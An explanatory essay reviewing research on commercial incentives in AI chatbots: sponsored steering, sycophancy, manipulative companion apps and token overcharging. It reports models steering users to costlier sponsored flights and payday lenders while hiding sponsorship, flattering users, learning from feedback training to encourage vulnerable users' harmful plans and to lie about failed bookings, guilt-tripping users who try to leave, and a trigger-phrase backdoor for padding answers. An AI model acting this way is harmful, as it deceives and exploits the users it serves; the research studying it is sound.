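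Readers saw the label while they were comparing books, unlike StubHub's buyers, who saw the fee only at checkout, so late timing can't explain the label's weak effect. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have made the connection and not minded, since a sponsored book can be a good one. In the labelled group, 60% said they had perceived no bias.

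A disclosure may work better if it explains what the chatbot is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Without a disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, it rose by 13.1. A third group saw the same label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

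The plain label failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to an AI system. The card gave them information they lacked, but reduced the persuasive effect by only half. It contained several facts, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Opinions about policy may also respond differently from purchases. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, warnings changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without making it less influential.

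Few sellers would show such a card voluntarily, because people who read it found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against the campaign. The plain AI label doesn't work, but it caused no such backlash, so a company free to choose its own disclosure has good reason to prefer it.

### Recommending the more expensive flight

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as the assistant on a flight-booking site and choose between two flights, one of which cost about twice as much and came from a sponsoring airline. The site's instructions encouraged the assistant to favour sponsors but did not require it. Choosing the sponsored flight would mean a clear loss for the customer, which the book experiment did not involve. But unlike the book experiment, this one had no real customers, so it shows what models recommend and not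 what people would buy.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. This spread suggests that the rates depend heavily on how a company trains its model. All of these models are now about a year old or more.

The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to users whose messages suggested they were well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). A rich traveller minds the extra cost less, but she gains nothing by paying it. When the researchers stated that a user could afford only the cheaper flight, the models still recommended the expensive one in 21% of trials.

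In a second test, the user asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models usually mentioned a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, but on average the models didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Even Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models least willing to recommend the expensive flight, left out the sponsorship in 98% of such replies.

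The most troubling result concerns payday loans. A user described serious money problems, and the instructions told the assistant to promote certain payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did. Wu and colleagues treat every such suggestion as harmful. That seems too strong for experienced borrowers, who forecast their borrowing well in the Indiana survey, but someone asking a chatbot about money trouble may well be new to payday loans.

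### Asking for a comparison table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on 12 models. Ten were open models, which anyone can download, and the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also in the original study. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Only three of the 12 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, so steering was less common than in the original study. Still, every model recommended it in at least 17% of trials.

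They then added a short request to the user's message and counted the sponsored recommendations again.

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

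The user's request for a table almost eliminated the steering. In GPT-4o, an operator instruction to serve only the customer cut sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the table request cut them to zero.

The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on which AI model was used to identify the flight each reply recommended. Across the three models used for this, the open models' average rate without any added request ranged from 47% to 71%. The rate after the table request stayed below 2% with all three.

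The table itself may have helped little. The request also told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone worked nearly as well. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule. This matters for purchases such as books, where price is little help in choosing. A reader can ask for a table of novels, but the chatbot still has to describe each one, and in the book experiment it steered people through its descriptions. A table also can't include a cheaper flight that the operator never gave the assistant.

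Where the request works, it is about the easiest defence a sophisticated user could have, since she only has to add one sentence when she suspects that she needs it. Maier and colleagues conclude that schools should teach such habits, and that price-comparison services will limit what sponsors can charge. The theory of hidden charges gives less reason for optimism about competition. It predicts that steering survives when it is easy to avoid, because users who know how to avoid it have little reason to leave for a transparent rival.

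Teaching users the defence could still do a lot of good. In the earlier example of a free chatbot, a third of the naive users could learn it before the provider had to start charging. Until then, the teaching would reduce the provider's profit without making the remaining naive users pay more.

It is unclear whether any of this would help the borrower. When Maier and colleagues repeated the payday loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They didn't test the users' requests in this scenario, and they doubt that someone in financial distress would stop to compare offers.

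The replication is also relevant to the prediction that steering will be heaviest where commissions are high. Raising the stated commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that rate by about 80 points. If this holds for newer models, an operator that wants recommendations to follow its commissions will have to explicitly tell the model to do this, which would leave written evidence that a regulator could find.

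### Chatbots as the buyer's adviser

Without such instructions, chatbots seem to be poor at selling. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined the first replies to 279 requests for purchase advice or recommendations in conversations with GPT models from 2023 to 2025. About 23% of the replies contained a phrase recommending something, and 39% contained a qualification such as "it depends". None contained a phrase that moves a sale forward, such as "add to cart" or "request a quote". In answers collected in 2026, GPT-5.4 used such phrases for about 10% of questions that mentioned buying or booking, and for none that only asked for a recommendation.

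Tannenbaum argues that a general assistant behaves like the buyer's adviser, and that this is probably good for users. His firm is commercially associated with Javo, an AI sales agent, so it benefits if shops think they need something other than ChatGPT. The larger problem is that he counted closing phrases like "add to cart", and a chatbot can steer a reader to a sponsored book without them, by praising it and neglecting the others. The absence of such phrases is evidence that the chatbot isn't pushing people to buy now, but it is weak evidence of which product they will buy.

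He also ran a small test in which GPT-5 nano answered the same five shoppers, first as a general assistant and then as a responsible sales representative. It proposed a next step in two cases as an assistant and in all five as a sales representative, but in each role it gave a clear and correct recommendation in only three. One shopper wanted an office but thought she might outgrow it after six months, and the sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but they fit the other experiments, in which a few lines of instruction changed whose interests the answer served.

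Training may have a stronger effect than instructions. Tannenbaum cites his earlier study of 14.8 million visits to 100 websites, in which Javo turned 21.6% more of the visitors who engaged with it into customers than a leading general-purpose model with the same tools. That figure comes from a company with a product to sell, and a higher conversion rate could result from better matches or more pressure.

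### What the instructions say in real products

The 61% figure is for a chatbot instructed to persuade, and no major provider has said it gives its chatbot such instructions. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* found no publicly documented product that let advertisers bid to place content inside the generated text of an answer. Microsoft said ads in its Copilot chatbot appear below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation. Perplexity, an AI search company, said sellers can't pay to appear in its product listings.

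If the companies' descriptions of their own products are accurate, the placement conditions are a better guide to today's large chatbots than the persuasion conditions, and placement alone changed few readers' choices. The comparison is rough because a labelled ad below an answer differs from an unlabelled book at the top of a list.

A shop's or travel site's own assistant is a closer match to the experiments. The site writes the assistant's instructions, earns money from sales and may earn more on some products than on others. It can rent the same models the researchers used, and the flight experiment suggests that a mild hint in the instructions would often be enough to make the assistant favor the more profitable products.

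## Experiments on flattering AI advice

Most chatbots lean towards their users' views without being told to, whereas a shop has to tell its chatbot to favour a sponsor. Leaning towards users' views helps a provider only if it brings users back, and it harms users only if they would do better with blunter advice. The best experiments seem to give conflicting results on both points.

### Advice about personal conflicts

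Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. In general requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 87% of the time. The models endorsed the act in 47% of statements describing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had blamed the writer in all of these cases, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

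The first two figures count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The Reddit figure is harder to interpret because the researchers chose only posts that the forum had condemned. The human rate therefore had to be zero, while a model that guessed at random would side with the writer about half the time.

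A stricter test is to give a model both sides of the same dispute. Naveed and Fain (2026) ran this test on 1,591 disputes in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* and found that GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, cleared both parties in 25% of them.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how approval affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that took either their side or the forum's. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Two of the three experiments, with 1,604 people in total, had already appeared in their 2025 preprint.

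After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. It made no difference whether the reply had a warm tone or whether participants thought a human had written it.

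Participants also trusted the approving version 6% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving version, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery.

These experiments compare an AI that approves with one that condemns, so the half-point gap in the live chats could mean that approval made people less willing to apologise or that condemnation made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and report that people often read neutral replies as approval. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who were unwilling to apologise may not have owed an apology.

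### Three weeks of conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral version. They had GPT-4o write an answer without taking a side, then removed any remaining validation in a second step. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, compared with a neutral one, did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that some of the effect they found came from the condemning version.

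Repeated use did have effects. In the main experiment, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of one. The conversations were about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also came to see the AI as more of an alternative to friends and family. The gap between their willingness to ask people for advice and to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different.

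The effects were small, even though the researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to matter. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and the AI didn't retain anything between conversations. A chatbot that remembers its users might have a stronger effect. The group without AI didn't take the weekly surveys, so the satisfaction result can't show whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

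Some people seek this kind of support knowingly. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation from ChatGPT. About 1.4% of the discussions concerned addiction to ChatGPT, and some of these users compared their dependence on its validation to an addiction.

### Decisions people make after a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann's model of sycophancy assumes that advice contains real information. They tested whether flattering advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Each of the 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares, giving money to a stranger or estimating a tax bill. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided without a chat, after a few minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or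 after a chat with a more sycophantic version.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of users with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, although only ten estimates were significant even at the 10% level. The clearest exception was how much people would pay for coffee, where the gap grew.

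Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. They had just answered survey questions about sycophancy, which may have made them give it too much weight.

Convergence is not always an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which is good evidence that it helped. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, and participants became more confident in those choices too, but flattery could have the same effect. A chatbot can also make people's choices converge by drawing them all towards its own typical choice, which may not suit them. In the experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, for example, GPT-4o gave away more and bet less than people did on average.

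The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user. This version shrank the convergence to 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. So flattery affects choices, but in the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed it. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic version. If convergence fell linearly with sycophancy, a chatbot with no slant would reduce the gap by about 0.39 standard deviations. That is only a guess, because users may already correct for the flattery they expect.

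### Why the results differ

| Study | Flattering AI compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | AI that condemned the user's actions | Attitudes to a conflict | Less willingness to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral AI | Attitudes to other people over three weeks | Slightly lower satisfaction |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary chatbot | No chat | Choices in 30 tasks | Opposing users ended up closer together |
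| Conlon and Schwardmann, extra flattery | Ordinary chatbot | Choices in 30 tasks | Most of the convergence disappeared |

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot, which approved of users about as often as commercial chatbots did, with an unusually condemning one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot. Both results can be true, because someone may decide better with a flattering adviser than alone, and better still with a blunt one.

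The type of decision probably matters too. A chatbot can explain how a tax bill works to someone who has misunderstood it. But when a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only that user's account, so it has less information to offset the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but their moral tasks mostly involved strangers and small sums of money. They accept that flattery may do more harm in matters closer to a person's identity.

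Another difference is that Cheng and colleagues mostly measured attitudes and intentions, while most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had money at stake. People who say they won't apologise may still apologise a week later. But sycophancy can also affect behaviour. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites another, by Li and colleagues, in which sycophantic answers significantly shifted users' choices.

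The amount of flattery also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann report that a study of political attitudes by Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, but that models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes changed people's views. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's own finding that extra sycophancy changes decisions.

### Whether flattery attracts users

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to condemnation, but no company is likely to launch a chatbot that treats every user as being in the wrong. A company deciding how much its chatbot should flatter needs to know the effect of slightly more or less flattery, and the finding provides little evidence about that.

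Conlon and Schwardmann's design is the most informative about the effect of adding flattery. After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task, knowing that this choice would be carried out for 1% of them. Extra sycophancy lowered the usefulness rating by 0.07 points on a five-point scale and enjoyment by 0.03. It also reduced the share who wanted the same chatbot by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65%, though this drop was significant only at the 10% level. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised that share by more than 5 points, so a better model attracted people more than flattery did.

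In one experiment, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss public policies with GPT-5.4-mini in its default form, in one of two more flattering forms, or in an "objective" form. The researchers told the objective form to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful. On a five-point scale, its users rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The flattering forms scored no better than the default.

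In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers to factual questions. The objective form ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most flattering form.

These results suggest that a company would lose approval by removing flattery but would not gain any by adding more. But only about 50 people used each form, so the experiment could have missed a small gain from extra flattery. Users may also have rated the objective form lower because of its tone rather than its disagreement. When Naveed and Fain had another 198 people revise emails with the chatbot's help, the forms made no detectable difference to the quality of the final draft. For a simple task like that, users may lose little by choosing the more pleasant assistant.

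People also chose flattery when they could compare it with other styles. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, and 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so their preference is not necessarily a mistake.

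None of these experiments measured revenue. Participants rated or chose a chatbot within minutes of using it, and the researchers did not track whether they renewed a subscription. A user who enjoys flattery today may cancel after it leads to a bad decision. Approval that leads to longer chats is also worth less to a provider that charges a flat fee.

### Training on users' approval

A chatbot can learn to flatter people even if the company never decided that it should. Developers train a model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly, and raters tend to prefer agreement. Users usually rate advice before they find out whether it was any good, so naive users may rate bad advice highly, and those ratings can end up in the training data.

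In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because ChatGPT had become too flattering. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before its general release had seemed to like it, so a short test of user approval failed to predict the public backlash. The problem predated that update, since the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' preprint came from a version of GPT-4o released in November 2024.

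Training on ratings can also teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

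The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

To see why training favours this, suppose two users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, and the other 98 give one only to sensible advice. A model that always gives sensible advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that always encourages gets two. A model that can tell the two groups apart and responds to each accordingly gets all 100. This resembles the discrimination between naive and sophisticated customers described earlier, except that nobody at the company has to look for the naive ones.

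Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored about the same on these tests after training as before. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, the model's test scores improved, but its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly changed, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

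Using a second AI to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another, a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

These experiments show that such training can produce harmful behaviour, including in a model with 27 billion parameters. They don't show that any commercial chatbot targets vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and the vulnerable ones rewarded harmful advice more consistently than real people probably would.

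### What later models do

Chatbots still favour their users' views, but they don't seem to be becoming more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with extra flattery. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024.

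One would expect this if companies gain nothing by adding flattery and lose approval by removing it. But the comparison covers only a model's first reply to the kinds of decision in the experiment, so it could miss changes in how chatbots behave during long conversations about a user's personal life.

Naveed and Fain also found a lot of sycophancy in a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. In its default form, the model gave the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of math, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the cases where it changed. The instructions for the objective form cut this share to 65%, with almost no change in the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

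## Audits of AI products on sale

Researchers wrote the instructions for most of the chatbots in the experiments above. To learn what companies' own products do, outsiders have to test them from the customer's side. They have done this with companion apps, services that bill by the token and the advertising in ChatGPT.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let users talk to an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Some users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness app. The share could exceed half among the longest conversations. A farewell shows that the user is about to leave, and the app can still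 reply before they do.

The researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers checked each reply for emotional pressure to stay. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish. Across all six apps, 374 of the 1,200 replies (31%) contained such pressure.

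De Freitas and colleagues sorted these replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments of their own.

| Reply to the farewell | Example | Share of the 374 replies | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| The chatbot will suffer | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
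| The user owes an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user will miss something | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The user may not go | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| No notice of the farewell | – | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | – | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies evidently combined tactics.

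De Freitas and colleagues call these replies a dark pattern, also known as deceptive design, which is an interface built so that users choose what they would not choose if they understood it. The audit documents the apps' replies but does not show that anyone designed the apps to produce them. Users create many of Character.ai's characters, and some may want a possessive one. A model could also learn to produce clingy replies in training without any instruction from the company.

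The link with revenue is weak too. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising, which earns more when people stay longer, but Chai also carried it and had the lowest rate of the five. Flourish was the only app without paid extras. It is also a public benefit corporation with a focus on mental health, so one app isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

### What the tactics achieve

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour by having 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. All five tactics kept them longer than the neutral goodbye did. The researchers report increases of up to 14 times, but the baseline was low because hardly anyone wrote anything more after a neutral goodbye.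 The most effective tactic added about 82 seconds.

Hinting that the user would miss something worked by making people curious. Anger also led people to write more, but not to stay longer, perhaps because they sent a short protest and left. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept anyone in the conversation. They then read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening.

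In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

In a third study, 1,137 people read one exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Neediness, attempts to restrain the user and demands for an answer made people rate themselves more likely to quit. The curiosity hook did not, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that wanted longer conversations without driving users away would therefore choose the hook. But these people saw only one message, and a user who gets the same hook every night may lose patience.

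Firms could make money here when users mispredict their own behaviour. For example, a user might open the app for ten minutes, not foreseeing that its reply to her goodbye will keep her there longer, and then see more advertisements or buy something. None of the experiments asked people how long they had expected to stay, so they show that the replies influence users but not that users fail to foresee this. It is also uncertain whether apps that charge a flat fee earn more when users stay longer.

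De Freitas and colleagues have no data on whether an app gains users if it lets people leave freely. Their results give some reason to doubt that it does, because people who don't blame an app for using the curiosity hook have little reason to look for an app without it.

### Heavy use and loss of control

Some people say they can't stop using chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use. They describe three patterns: escape into role-play, attachment to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner, and endless pursuit of information. In their account, all three involve a chatbot giving people exactly what they want for almost no effort. Users reported symptoms familiar from other addictions, including conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after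 trying to cut down.

AI products can also be hard to leave. In 2025, Character.AI's account deletion page warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". DellaVigna and Malmendier predicted that firms with naive customers would make leaving difficult, and this warning does so by appealing to users' emotions.

These accounts can't show how common the problem is, because Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and so found people who already saw themselves that way. They also cite critics who doubt that "addiction" is the right word, because there is little evidence that chatbots disrupt people's lives. Other research they cite links dependence on chatbots to depression and anxiety, but people who are already depressed may turn to chatbots for company.

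The number of hours someone spends on an app is even weaker evidence. Suppose three women each talk to an AI companion for three hours every evening. The first planned to, enjoys it and would make the same choice again. The second knows she will stay for three hours and wishes she wouldn't, so she has a self-control problem but isn't naive. The third is naive, because she expects to stop after half an hour every time. All three look identical in the company's records.

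Researchers could tell them apart with the methods of the payday loan study. The third woman's forecasts would not match the app's records, and the second would put an unusually high value on a reward for using the app less. Reports of relapse are more informative than hours of use because they show that a plan failed, although someone who has relapsed five times may no longer expect the sixth attempt to work.

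### How a seller can miscount tokens

Customers who pay by the token can't check the bill. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model may produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees only the word and can't tell how many tokens the model produced.

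Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest service charges $10 per million tokens, and a dishonest one runs the same model, charges $5 and reports twice as many tokens. Both earn the same on every answer, but a customer who compares only prices per token will choose the dishonest service. The price per token is the base price here, and the extra tokens are the add-on.

One possible safeguard is to make sellers publish the probability the model gave each token. A customer could then challenge a split that the model would almost never produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But a seller can overcharge without finding the longest one. Their simple method splits a few tokens, checks once whether the result is plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. With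 one small model on an unusually random setting, it raised the bill by 0.3% to 11%, depending on how many unlikely tokens the model's settings allowed. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the check.

They then ask what kind of price would remove the temptation, and consider prices that add up token by token. Suppose two ways of splitting a text have different prices. Whenever the model produces the cheaper split, the seller gains by reporting the more expensive one. To remove the incentive, every split of the same text must therefore cost the same. One possible split is into single characters, because each character is also a token in its own right. The price of a text must then equal the total price of its characters:

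price = Σ (number of times a character appears) × (price of that character)

If all characters cost the same, the customer pays for the length of the text. "Damascus" costs eight times the price of a character, whichever tokens the seller reports. With a price per token, the charge no longer depends only on length if any token is longer than one character.

The proof covers only prices that add up in this way. A flat fee per answer would also remove the reason to miscount, but users would pay as much for one word as for a long report.

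A seller could charge by the character instead of by the token and keep its average profit by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. Its profit on individual answers would vary, because its costs would still depend on tokens. In a test with one small model and a 20% profit margin, about 92% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable ones had fewer characters per token than average. Answers in languages other than English often do too, so a seller might become less willing to serve people who write in those languages.

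### Longer answers and larger bills

Pricing by the character stops a seller from miscounting, but the seller can still make the answer longer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of lengthening answers on four open models in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*. The simplest added a hidden instruction to check the answer from several perspectives. The most elaborate retrained the model to ramble when its input contained a secret phrase.

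Each method made answers to multiple-choice questions at least ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. An AI judge rated 97% of the answers produced with the hidden instruction as natural, almost the same as for ordinary answers, but only 25% of those from the retrained models. The largest increase was 720-fold, but the researchers had capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so the normal answers in that case must have averaged fewer than six tokens. A ten-page report could not be lengthened by the same factor.

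This shows that padding is possible and could be profitable. Chen and colleagues looked for it in services on sale by asking each question twice, the second time with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. The second answer should be much longer if the service is honest, but only a little longer if the service already pads its answers, because a padded answer is hard to pad further.

A question scores one point if the answer grows by 60% or less and two points if it doesn't grow at all. The audit covers 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is three or more. On average, it wrongly flagged honest models in less than 2% of laboratory audits, but the rate was 7.3% for one model with a plain instruction to be helpful.

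In September 2026, the researchers applied the test to 15 third-party services that sold access to OpenAI's GPT models, and it flagged seven. If the laboratory error rates hold for these models, chance would explain at most about one of the flags.

These findings may not hold, because Chen and colleagues set the test's thresholds with small open models. None of the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini scored any points, while seven of the 11 selling newer models reached the threshold, six of them with exactly three points. Newer models may reason at length by default, which would make an honest service look guilty. But services that advertised the same model sometimes got different results. Of the two selling GPT-5.6 Luna, one scored three points and the other zero. Repeating the test on OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the newer models themselves cause the high scores.

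Chen and colleagues say that a flag does not prove deliberate padding, and they don't name the services. They also cite an audit of gateways, companies that resell access to many models, which found bills that deviated by up to 62.8%. That is closer to evidence of overcharging, though the deviations may be accidental. So far, the case against token sellers rests mainly on a strong motive, a proven method and some suspicious results.

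A naive customer compares prices per token as if the number of tokens were fixed. A sophisticated customer compares the total cost of a finished task, which is easy for a company that runs the same task thousands of times. A spending limit caps the loss but doesn't reveal whether the seller padded the answers. Reputation may restrain the largest providers, but Artola Velasco and colleagues note that the market increasingly includes small ones with less to lose. Neither study followed customers to see whether honest sellers win their business.

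### How ChatGPT selects advertisements

ChatGPT's advertisements, which started in the United States, go only to logged-in adults on the Free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also tries to exclude anyone under 18, partly by predicting users' ages, according to its undated guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her past responses to advertisements, according to a company statement quoted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026). According to the guide, it uses information from outside the current conversation only if personalisation is on. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked their advertisement, but do not see the chats.

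Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* reports that advertisers write "context hints", short descriptions of when someone might want their product, rather than buying keywords as they would on a search engine. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a custom language model then uses several messages to infer what the user wants and runs an auction.

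The auction weights bids by relevance, and the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up. In a simplified example, a hotel bids $2 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and a campsite bids $1.50 with a score of 0.8. The campsite wins by 1.2 to 1.0 and pays $1.25 a click, because $1.25 × 0.8 equals the hotel's 1.0. The weighting gives OpenAI a reason to show advertisements that suit the conversation, but it doesn't measure whether the product is good value.

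The winning advertisement appears below the answer and carries a label. At first, OpenAI kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance advertisements, and it had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

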